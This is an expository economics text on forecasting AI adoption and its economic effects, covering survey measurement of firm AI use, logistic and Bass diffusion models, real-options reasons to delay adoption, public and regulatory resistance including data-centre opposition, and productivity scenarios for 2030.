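Allen thinks much of the gap between the Census Bureau's 18% estimate of AI adoption and the Atlanta Fed's 78% arises because the Atlanta Fed weights each firm by its number of employees. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with at least 250 make up only 0.9% of the total, but they employ 56% of workers and are the heaviest users of AI.

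The weighting seems to explain less than that. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* applies the same kind of weighting to the Census Bureau's survey, and the share rises from 18% to 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points. The rest must come from differences in the questions, the people who answered them and the firms that agreed to take part.

The wording of a survey question can have a large effect on the measured adoption rate. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, points out that a firm that used AI only to answer customers' questions might reasonably have said no. About 10% of firms said yes in September 2025. The Bureau then asked about "any of its business functions", and 17.3% said yes in mid-November, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every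 two weeks*, a compilation of the Census figures by the consultancy Kent Applied. Allen calculates that the change raised the rate by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, where a firm can easily use AI in the office but not on the production line.

Around one in ten respondents to the Census survey said they did not know whether their firm used AI. Workers sometimes use it without the firm having decided to. Bonney and colleagues found workers using AI for tasks in 23% of firms, five points more than the share of firms that reported using it in a business function. Executives know more about company policy, but Allen suspects that they now feel some pressure to say they use AI. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), executives in four countries reported that 69% of their firms used AI and that they themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours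 a week.

These surveys are useful for different forecasts. The Census figure suits a forecast of how many firms use AI, the workers' survey suits one about jobs, and hours of use are the closest match for a forecast of output.

### The logistic curve and the Bass model

Forecasters usually assume that adoption follows an S-shaped curve. The logistic curve, which Griliches fitted to hybrid corn, is the simplest:

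share at time t = c ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (t − m)))

Here c is the ceiling, the share that adoption eventually approaches. The speed, k, sets how steep the curve is, and the midpoint, m, is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. The constant e is about 2.718. The economic model in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) multiplies this curve by a measure of AI's capability. Chen assumes, rather than estimates, a ceiling of 80% of the tasks AI can do.

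The marketing scholar Frank Bass published a model in 1969 that separates two reasons for adopting a product:

rate of new adoption = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, so 1 − F is the share still to come. Outside influence, p, is the yearly rate at which the remaining customers adopt because of advertising, news or a sales call, whatever other customers do. Imitation, q, measures how much that rate rises as more people adopt. Multiplying F by the ceiling gives the share of the whole population. Starting from zero, the time until half of the eventual adopters have the product is:

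years to halfway = ln(2 + q ÷ p) ÷ (p + q)

In 1990 Sultan, Farley and Lehmann reviewed past uses of such models and found average values of about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. With those values, adoption reaches its halfway point after 6.5 years. Doubling p (outside influence) shortens this to 4.8 years, while doubling q (imitation) shortens it to 4.2. If p is zero and a few customers already have the product, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve with speed q.

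Outside influence could be unusually strong for AI, because software companies add it to programs that firms already own. Imitation should matter more for reorganising work, because managers want to see that a competitor has profited from it. The Bass model also assumes that nobody gives up a product, so a firm that tried AI and abandoned it would still count as an adopter. The Census Bureau counts only firms that used AI in the past two weeks.

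### The ceiling problem

A logistic curve has three unknowns, so two readings can determine only two of them. The forecaster has to supply the third, usually the ceiling.

Suppose 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, eight months later. If c is the ceiling on adoption, L = ln(share ÷ (c − share)) rises by k every year. With a ceiling of 100%, L goes from −1.516 to −1.266 over the eight months, so k is 0.376 a year. L reaches zero when the share is 50%, which takes 1.266 ÷ 0.376, or about 3.4 years from July 2026. The first row of the table gives the result for three ceilings. The other rows use the exact Census readings that Kent Applied lists.

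| Readings | 50% of firms if the ceiling is 100% | If it is 60% | If it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (November 2025) and 22% (July 2026) | November 2029 | April 2031 | Never |
| 17.3% (16 November 2025) and 21.8% (26 July 2026) | August 2029 | December 2030 | Never |
| 17.3% (16 November 2025) and 24.6% (4 October 2026) | December 2028 | December 2029 | Never |

Ten more weeks of data made the dates eight months to a year earlier. The right ceiling is still unclear, because the three curves in the first row give similar predictions. They predict 23.0%, 23.2% and 23.3% for early October 2026, all below the actual figure, and 26%, 29% and 29% for July 2027. Much of the period the forecaster cared about will have passed before the data can be used to distinguish a ceiling of 60% from one of 100%.

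Evidence about the ceiling therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as the groups that adopted first. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50% to 60% already used AI around the end of 2025. A ceiling of 30% for all firms is possible only if small firms stay far behind permanently. Some might, because a two-person roofing company may have little use for AI, and some owners will refuse it on principle. But better products can raise the ceiling, so a forecaster should assign probabilities to several possible ceilings and revise them as products improve.

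A forecast based on two readings also has a wide margin of error. The Census Bureau gets about 20,000 responses to each survey. With a sample that size, random sampling alone can put a figure near 20% off by up to about half a point either way, and weighting the responses widens that margin. If the true figures were 19% and 21%, a curve with a ceiling of 100% would reach half of firms in August 2033. If they were 17% and 23%, it would do so around the end of August 2028. An error of one point either way in each reading can therefore spread the forecast date over five years.

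Another weakness is the low response rate. Bonney and colleagues report that only about 10% of businesses responded during their study, and the margins of error do not account for the possibility that businesses interested in AI are more likely to reply. The example's two readings also come from different samples. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*, the Bureau selects new businesses every year, and it finished collecting from the previous sample on 26 July 2026. The change seems to have made little difference here, since the last reading from the old sample was 21.5% and the first from the new one was 21.8%.

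The choice of measure can affect the forecast as much as the choice of ceiling. In the workers' survey, the share using AI for work at all rose from 31.0% to 40.7% in the year to November 2025, while the share using it daily rose from 9.1% to 12%. With a ceiling of 100% for both, the share using AI at all would reach 50% around October 2026, and the share using it daily would reach 50% in spring 2032.

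### Why a firm may rationally wait

A smooth curve describes adoption but doesn't explain why a firm that would benefit from AI might wait. One explanation comes from real options theory, which assigns a value to the ability to postpone an investment. A firm that can't recover the cost of installing a system may do better to wait until it knows more.

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, applies this idea to AI. A firm has two periods and three choices. It can install AI fully now, run a small pilot, or wait. In each period that it uses AI, it earns:

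gain = value of the task × the firm's skill with AI × quality of the AI

A firm that installs AI now gains in both periods, but its system captures only part of the improvement in AI between them. A firm that waits sees how good AI has become and then installs it only if doing so is profitable. A pilot costs a little and earns nothing itself, but it makes the firm more skilled, and the firm can still decline to go further.

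In Tewari's example the task's value is 1, the firm's skill is 0.8 and the current quality of AI is 1. Full installation costs 2 and raises the firm's skill to 1.0 in the second period, while a pilot costs 0.12 and raises it to 1.2. The firm values a gain in the second period at 95% of one today. If it expects quality to reach 1.8 and its system would capture 20% of the improvement, the system's effective quality in the second period is 1.16. Installing now is then worth:

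0.8 − 2 + 0.95 × 1.0 × 1.16 = −0.10

The expected gain of 0.8 × 1.8, or 1.44, is less than the cost of 2, but waiting is still worth 0.01 because quality might turn out much better than expected, and if it doesn't, the firm spends nothing. The next table compares the choices when the firm expects slower and faster progress.

| Expected quality in the second period | Install now, capturing 20% of progress | Install now, capturing 80% | Pilot | Wait |
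|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | −0.10 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

Faster progress makes every choice more valuable. For a system that is hard to upgrade, it raises the value of installing now by 0.11, of waiting by 0.15 and of a pilot by 0.61. A firm with such a system therefore has more reason to want AI, but also more reason to postpone the full commitment. In the first row, installing now is justified only if the system captures at least 48% of future progress. In the second row, the threshold is 73%.

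Greater uncertainty about progress has a similar effect. It makes waiting or running a pilot more valuable, because either option lets the firm avoid bad outcomes. If expected quality stays the same, the value of installing now doesn't change.

The argument for delaying adoption applies better to some products than to others. A chatbot subscription costs little to start and improves whenever the developer releases a new model, so there is little reason to wait. A bank that rebuilds its claims department around one model's strengths and weaknesses has far more to lose. Appel and colleagues found signs that complex uses depend on giving a model the right information, which some firms can't do without expensive work on their data. That work may keep its value when the model changes, so a firm could sensibly start it now and postpone the rest.

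Tewari's numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real firms, and Tewari works for a company that invests in AI. The basic model also leaves out competition. If a rival could take a firm's customers while it waits, the firm should install sooner. Pilots can also drag on because nobody wants to make a decision, and an outsider would find it hard to tell that from a sensible delay.

The main consequence for forecasters is that the four measures can diverge. The Census survey counts a firm running a pilot as a user, so the measure of any use can rise quickly while few firms reorganise their work. Firms that postponed commitments might then make them at about the same time, once progress slows or systems become easier to upgrade. A curve fitted to data from the pilot years would not predict this later rise in commitments.

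### Flat readings in late 2025

In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". The chart was based on the Census Bureau's old, narrower question. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the adoption rate, averaged over six surveys, had fallen from a peak of about 14% to 12%. Some readers could have taken this as a sign that adoption was reaching its ceiling.

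The Bureau collected no data from 1 October to 13 November because of a federal government shutdown, and then it changed the survey question. From mid-November to the end of December, the share of all firms using AI stayed between 17.2% and 17.8%. In early February 2026 it was still 17.5%.

Adoption then rose in almost every month, to 24.6% by early October. The programmer Simon Willison updated Apollo's chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) and found that adoption among large firms had risen from around 30% in February to 40.7%. The rise since February is a fair comparison, but comparing the 40.7% with the 12% of a year earlier would exaggerate the growth, because those two figures come from different survey questions.

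Willison also found that the Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, following an executive order. It now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The first two readings with this wording were 24.2% and 25.0%. A forecaster should treat them as the start of a new series until there are enough to compare with the old one.

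Other evidence showed growth during the flat period. Allen notes that the workers' survey recorded its fastest quarterly growth up to that point in the three months to November 2025. That survey had also given a false alarm a year earlier, when use for work fell from 33.3% to 31.0% in one quarter and then grew in each of the next six.

Firms' own plans also helped predict adoption. In surveys between November 2025 and January 2026, 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and the July readings of actual use were within half a percentage point of that. But plans can be too cautious. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys up to early May, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later. Actual use rose above that range in August.

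The Census Bureau divides its survey sample into six panels and surveys one every two weeks, so consecutive readings come from different businesses. The fall from 18.9% in late January to 17.5% in early February was between readings from two panels. The second panel's reading had been 17.3% twelve weeks earlier and was 19.5% twelve weeks later.

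## Public acceptance and regulation

A product can be reliable, affordable and plentiful and still fail to spread because people object to it. Customers may decline to use it, organised groups may block it, or regulators may require approval first. Forecasters need to account for each of these differently.

When some people refuse a product, the ceiling on its adoption is lower. Suppose AI systems issue 1% of new American prescriptions without a doctor's review, and the share follows a logistic curve with a speed of 0.5 a year. With a ceiling of 100%, the share reaches 10% in 4.8 years. This takes 5.1 years with a ceiling of 40% and 6.7 years with a ceiling of 15%. If the ceiling is below 10%, the share never reaches 10%. Refusal therefore has little effect on the date unless the ceiling is close to or below the forecaster's threshold.

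Organised opposition is better described by a hazard rate, the chance that a project still alive at the start of a year is halted during that year. If the rate is constant:

chance of surviving n years = (1 − hazard rate)^n

A product with a 5% hazard rate has a 60% chance of lasting ten years.

Required approval adds a lag. Approval can also fail, so it needs a probability as well as a duration.

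### Where people refuse AI

Simon Friis and James Riley ran the broadest study of how resistance to AI varies by occupation. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Participants rated each occupation in their sample twice, first for AI as it is now and then for an imagined AI that does the job better and more cheaply than people. Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI in a job is wrong whatever the benefits.

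The public supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI and 58% with better, cheaper AI. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post that reprints the study's abstract, reports that people ruled out automating 12% of occupations on principle. That leaves about 30% that people did not support automating even with better, cheaper AI, but did not rule out on principle. On a repugnance scale from 1 to 7, automating clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86 and file clerks 2.17.

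The 58% and 88% figures cannot be used directly as ceilings because they count occupations, and a single occupation can employ millions of people or a few hundred. They also apply only to AI that replaces the worker. Support for AI as an assistant was about 94% even with current systems, according to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026). A therapist's clients, for example, might accept software that writes up the notes but refuse to confide in it.

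Other experiments suggest that people object most when AI makes a moral judgement. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), an experiment with 302 participants, found that preference for AI averaged 47 when it checked whether people followed moral rules and 34 when it made the moral decision itself. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) compared the reasons people gave for their views on different uses of AI. For the two least acceptable uses, an AI primary school teacher and an AI lawyer, 30% and 22% of the reasoning appealed to a rule, such as the belief that human interaction is better. For IT support, 91% of the reasoning weighed costs against benefits, so a better product could change more minds.

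Medicine provides the clearest cases of people turning down better performance. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, patients discussing an operation preferred a human doctor with less accurate information to a more accurate AI on its own. Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, randomly assigned American adults to read about doctors who did or did not use AI. Trust and willingness to seek care were lowest when the doctor used AI extensively, according to a summary in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*.

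Hospital patients in several countries were more positive. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 62% of 12,652 respondents had a favourable view of facilities that use AI to help with diagnosis. The review *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* reports that most cancer patients want a doctor who uses AI, though some would trust AI alone if it were more accurate. A forecaster should therefore expect much lower maximum adoption of AI diagnosis without a doctor than of the same software with a doctor's approval.

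### Whether people do what they say

Riley warns that his participants were answering a hypothetical question and may be less comfortable with automation once it starts. He and Friis also did not ask people about their own occupations. Participants' answers could also understate acceptance, because someone who dislikes the idea of an AI doctor may still use one when the alternative is a long wait.

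In tests of behaviour, people show some reluctance to use AI, but not outright refusal. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine* describes an older experiment in which Longoni and colleagues offered people a free stress diagnosis. The sign-up rate was 40% when a human would make the diagnosis and 26% when an equally accurate computer would. A forecaster could take this to mean that the ceiling on uptake is about a third lower for AI, at least at first.

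People may also like AI's work more than they like the idea of it. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* cites a 2023 study in which health professionals, who did not know which answer was which, chose a chatbot's answers to medical questions over a doctor's 78.6% of the time. This result reflects the quality of the answers and is weak evidence of whom a patient would consult. *Artificial intelligence in genomic medicine* quotes a poll, taken years before the current models, in which 17% of American adults reported using chatbots for health information at least monthly.

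Workers' stated resistance to AI is similarly hard to interpret. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,005 workers by Software Finder, a software marketplace, in which half said they were actively resisting new AI tools. Yet the share of American workers who used generative AI for their jobs was still rising. Stated enthusiasm is also a poor guide to actual use. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Anthropic's Claude chatbot use.

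People who say they will refuse AI are probably most likely to follow through when they give up little by refusing and when a few people can act for everyone. Someone who stops using chatbots loses a useful service, but a resident who blocks a data centre loses very little, since chatbots work just as well from a data centre in another state.

### Opposition to data centres

In August 2026, 75% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, up from about 50% a year earlier. Random Length News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) cites a finding by the news and data company Heatmap that developers had cancelled at least $260 billion of projects in 2026 after sustained local opposition, about half of it in the three months to the end of September. More than 300 cities, towns and counties have banned or paused construction, according to Jefferson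 Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026), and in July New York's governor paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more.

Other trackers give different totals because they count different things. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists 75 projects worth about $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter. For the second quarter, Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). A delayed project may still open, so these figures can't be added to Heatmap's. A forecaster should follow one tracker over time.

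According to Heatmap's data, developers cancelled about half of the projects that met a local backlash in 2026. If those projects had faced opposition for nine months on average, a rough estimate of the hazard rate is 1 − 0.5^(12/9), or about 60% a year.

That rate applies only to contested projects. Suppose a quarter of all projects are contested and the rest are safe. The average hazard rate is then 15% a year, which implies that 72% of projects survive two years. Calculating the two groups separately gives 79%, because most of the contested projects fail early. A forecaster who applies one average rate for many years will predict too many cancellations.

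Developers can also move a cancelled project elsewhere. If each site has a chance q of being lost after a year's work, and the developer keeps trying, the average delay is q ÷ (1 − q) years. That is three months if q is 20% and a year if it is 50%. Opposition therefore mostly delays growth in the total supply of computing, as long as some places remain willing to host data centres. Fewer places may be willing in future. The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* reports a freeze on planning permission for the largest new data centres in Scotland and months of protests in Seoul.

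#### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of data centres waiting to join the state's electricity grid and paused approvals until the audit was finished. Developers had by then requested connections for an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*).

The audit was narrower than that total suggests. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) explains that it covered "Batch Zero", the first 250 to 300 of more than 1,800 projects in the queue, which the grid operator, ERCOT, planned to study together. Even so, Batch Zero would need about 200 gigawatts, more than twice the grid's record peak demand. ERCOT already intended to check these projects, so some of the delay would have happened without the order.

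In September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. The regulator resumed in November, after ERCOT reported that it had finished gathering information on community impacts, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX soon received an air pollution permit for a $24 billion project.

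By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium until legislators pass stricter rules. On 3 December, KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that 95% of the audited projects had answered ERCOT's questions, but only six had agreed to publish their answers. ERCOT planned to finish by 10 December and present its findings a week later.

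The pause on grid approvals will therefore have lasted at least four months. Hinojosa takes office in January. According to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*, she doubts she can stop projects that already have approval, and a bill backed by a majority of the state senate would bring in new rules in September 2027. If her moratorium lasted until then, it would delay projects without approval by another seven or eight months. A forecaster who gives this an even chance would add about four months to the expected delay for those projects.

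Opposition to data centers also affects their financing. American banks now look more closely at local support and permits before they lend, according to *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*, a Swedish news report from Dagens PS. According to the report, Goldman Sachs expects only about 60% of the American data center capacity planned for 2027 to open on time, though shortages of power and equipment also cause delays.

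### What drug approval teaches

Approval is easiest to forecast for medicines, because thousands of drugs have gone through the same phases. Phase 1 tests safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or existing treatment in a larger group. The company then applies to the regulator. The averages in the table come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, a 2021 report by the American industry association BIO and its partners.

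| Phase | Average duration | Share that go on to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52.0% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 28.9% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 57.8% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 90.6% |
| All four | 10.5 years | 7.9% |

Before phase 1, a company has to find a promising molecule and test it in animals. Paul and colleagues estimated in 2010 that this takes about 5.5 years, of which 4.5 are discovery. That brings the full path to 16 years, so a project that starts in January 2027 would win approval in January 2043. If AI made discovery three times as fast, approval would come in 2040, and if it made discovery instant, approval would come in mid-2038. Faster discovery would not speed up approval for drugs already in phase 1.

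Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, was the leading drug in 2026 for which AI both chose the biological target and designed the molecule. In a phase 2a trial published in 2025, 71 patients with a lung-scarring disease took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group, a promising result from a small trial. Under a looser definition of "AI-designed", Takeda's zasocitinib is further ahead, with two successful phase 3 trials in psoriasis. Its designers used software that combines physics simulations with machine learning, but the target was already well known.

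AI could bring forward a treatment for a given disease more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail than by speeding up discovery, because researchers would have to start again less often. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that AI-discovered molecules succeeded 80–90% of the time in phase 1 and about 40% of the time in phase 2, although very few had completed phase 2. Using 85% and 40% in the table raises the overall success rate from 7.9% to 18%. If a company tests ten independent candidates, the chance of at least one approval rises from 56% to 86%.

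Clinical trials can sometimes be much faster than usual. American regulators authorised the first covid-19 vaccine 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. The companies overlapped the trial phases, governments paid in advance, and infection was so common that results came in quickly. A treatment meant to prevent decline over five years can't be tested that quickly.

### Engineered insulin and engineered crops

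Public opposition delayed one use of genetic engineering but did not stop another. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments at Harvard and MIT. A panel of residents studied the risks, and in early 1977 the council allowed the work under safety rules. In 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by engineered bacteria, which later replaced insulin from animals.

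American farmers began planting genetically engineered crops on a large scale in 1996, and these now cover more than 90% of the country's maize and soybean fields. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004. Most member states later banned growing them, and European farmers still plant very few.

A forecaster could have predicted much of this. *Europe ambivalent on biotechnology*, published in 1997, reported a late-1996 survey of people across the European Union about several uses of biotechnology. Respondents supported medical uses more than food uses. They would accept some risk from a useful product, but they rejected uses they had moral doubts about. A forecaster could also have seen that diabetics gained from a reliable supply of insulin, whereas shoppers saw no advantage in a soybean that tolerated weedkiller and could easily buy something else. European approval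 also depended on national governments, which opponents could pressure.

It was harder to foresee that Americans would accept the same crops with little protest. A forecast based only on the product would have missed this difference, which was partly due to Europeans' distrust of food regulators after the outbreak of mad cow disease.

Public acceptance is a bigger obstacle for data centres than for coding assistants. Neighbours of a data centre put up with the noise and worry about their electricity bills, most of the benefits go elsewhere, and a council vote can stop construction. With a coding assistant, the programmer who could refuse it also benefits from it.

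### Regulation as delay and as reassurance

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that regulation can both slow and speed the spread of AI. They describe about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores. Most still rely on decades-old statistical methods, largely because newer ones are harder to check for safety. They expect regulators to keep enforcing such safety limits. But they also say that an American law passed in 2000 built trust in online commerce by making electronic signatures valid, and that federal rules issued in 2016 encouraged the use of small drones by settling what was allowed.

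Economists have long argued about whether regulation slows the spread of new products more than it helps. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that a 1962 American law requiring proof that drugs work had cut the number of new drugs by more than half with little gain in quality. Defenders of regulation reply that bad products also slow adoption. Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust in AI, and an accident ended Cruise's driverless taxi business.

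The regulator's own review takes 1.3 of the 10.5 years that drugs spend in trials and review. Since 92% of drugs that enter trials never win approval, doctors and insurers would want much of the same evidence even if no law required it. Regulation adds only the time beyond what they would demand anyway.

A rule can delay early adoption but bring later adoption forward. Suppose licensing AI diagnosis postpones its launch by two years, but clear liability and public trust then raise the speed of the adoption curve from 0.4 to 0.6 a year. With a starting share of 1% and a ceiling of 100%, use reaches 5% after 4.8 years with the rule and 4.1 years without it. It reaches 10% after six years in both cases, and 50% after 9.7 years with the rule and 11.5 years without it.

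## From adoption to measured economic effects

A firm can use AI every day without producing more. Its staff may spend the time they save on learning the tool or checking its work, or they may finish their part sooner and then wait for someone else. A forecaster who has predicted when AI will spread therefore still needs to estimate how long after adoption output will measurably change, and by how much.

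### The productivity J-curve

In 2021, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained why a useful technology can at first seem to lower productivity. Firms that adopt it spend money and staff time on retraining and new procedures. Statisticians count these costs but mostly do not count the results as an investment, even though the firm will profit from them for years. Measured productivity dips during the reorganisation and rises afterwards, so its graph looks like a J.

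Suppose an insurer has 100 staff who produce $10 million of output a year. For two years, eight of them redesign how the company handles claims, and measured output falls to $9.2 million a year, an 8% drop in productivity. In the third year all 100 return to ordinary work, and the new procedures raise output to $11 million, putting productivity 10% above where it started. The initial fall in productivity is misleading because the eight people were building something valuable, and the later gain is partly a return on their work. The insurer does not make up the lost output until the fourth year.

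The three economists estimated that American TFP in 2017 would have been about 16% higher than the official figure if statisticians had counted the hidden investment that accompanied computers and software. Similarly, an IMF column (2026) points out that companies often record the cost of training AI models and refining data as an expense, not an investment. It argues that GDP (gross domestic product, the total output of an economy) therefore overstates AI's immediate contribution, because it includes spending on data centres, and understates AI's wider effect on productivity.

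The J-curve can also be used to explain away a lack of benefit from AI, because productivity could be flat either because firms are investing in reorganisation or because AI is not helping them. A forecaster who relies on the J-curve should look for direct evidence of the investment, such as staff time spent redesigning work. Since few firms have reorganised so far, much of the dip may still lie ahead.

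### Weak links

Some tasks hold back the rest, and *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls them weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because of a faulty seal, however well its other parts worked. Jones also notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

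The arithmetic is simple if a job needs its tasks in fixed proportions. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast:

increase in output = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

If AI does half of the work ten times as fast, output rises 1.8-fold. If it does the same work a million times as fast, output only doubles. Automating more of the work helps far more than speeding up what AI already does. If AI does 90% of the work almost instantly, output can rise tenfold, and at 99% it can rise a hundredfold. Much of the dispute about AI and growth is therefore about how much work people will still have to do.

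Real economies are more flexible, because customers can buy more of whatever gets cheaper. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when proportions are fixed. Tasks act as weak links when it is below one. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) puts it well below one, based on past American growth. In their model, AI accelerates growth very slowly. They project that output will be 4% higher in 2040 than it would otherwise be, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. The results depend heavily on the assumed pace of automation. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026).

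Weak links are directly visible in software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. The formula gives the same 30% increase if coding is 36% of the work behind a release, AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Programmers still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it.

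The missing downloads suggest another weak link, since users have limited time to try new software. But downloads are an imperfect measure of value, because they leave out programs that companies write for themselves and improvements that may help existing users without attracting new ones. Still, a forecast of the software industry's output based on coding activity would have been far too high.

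### One formula, two forecasts

Daron Acemoglu published a forecast of AI's effect on TFP in 2024, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel published another the same year. They used the same formula:

TFP gain = share of the economy in tasks AI can affect × share of those worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of the cost

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists their inputs side by side. Because the inputs are multiplied together, the last column of the table uses logarithms to assign each input a share of the difference.

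| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy in tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 | 100% |

The first two inputs account for four fifths of the difference. If Acemoglu had used Aghion and Bunel's figure for the tasks AI can affect and kept his other inputs, his forecast would have tripled to 2.0%. Also using their figure for the share of those tasks worth automating would have raised it to 4.3%.

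Acemoglu's 23% figure comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues. It is probably too low for language models because they need much less customisation.

The formula gives the size of the gain but not its timing. Both forecasts cover ten years because the economists assumed the gain would arrive within that time. If adoption took 20 years, Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% gain would add about a third of a percentage point to annual growth instead of two thirds.

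The formula also describes a one-off gain. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. A technology that leads to further inventions, as the dynamo did, or improves research itself, as the microscope did, can raise growth for much longer. The formula leaves out both effects.

### Three scenarios for 2030

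Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, add the missing dates. They start with three quantities that change over time:

- m is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, weighted by pay.
- d, or diffusion, is the share of those tasks' individual performances that people or firms actually carry out with AI. For example, a law firm might review some contracts with AI and others without it.
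- a is the gain per task, in logarithms. A value of 0.45 means that productivity on the task rises by 57%.

Labour receives about 60% of income, so:

TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

The economists estimate that m was 14% and d was 10% in mid-2026, so people and firms were using AI for 1.4% of all the work in the economy. The table gives their three scenarios for the start of 2030. They compare output in each scenario with output in an economy that has no AI and grows by 2% a year.

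| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of all work done with AI (m × d) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| TFP above the path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
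| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The model also separates work that AI does alone from work that it helps a person do. For a given gain per task, the split between the two has little effect on TFP but a large effect on wages and jobs. In the extreme scenario, AI does 90% of its work alone and creates no new tasks for people. Pay in office, sales, professional and management jobs falls 11.5% below what it would be without AI, while pay in all other jobs rises 34% above it. Unemployment rises because people who lose office jobs need time to move into other occupations.

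#### Where the extra GDP comes from

GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP because firms install more capital, such as computers and buildings. The model puts capital at about 3.5 times GDP, or roughly $117 trillion in 2030 without AI. The substantial scenario requires 13.8% more capital, an additional $16 trillion or so, and the extreme scenario requires 56% more, an additional $66 trillion or so. JPMorgan expected worldwide AI investment to total $5.5 trillion through 2030. The comparison is rough because the model's capital includes ordinary factories and offices, but it suggests that limits on financing and construction could prevent the extreme scenario even if AI were capable enough.

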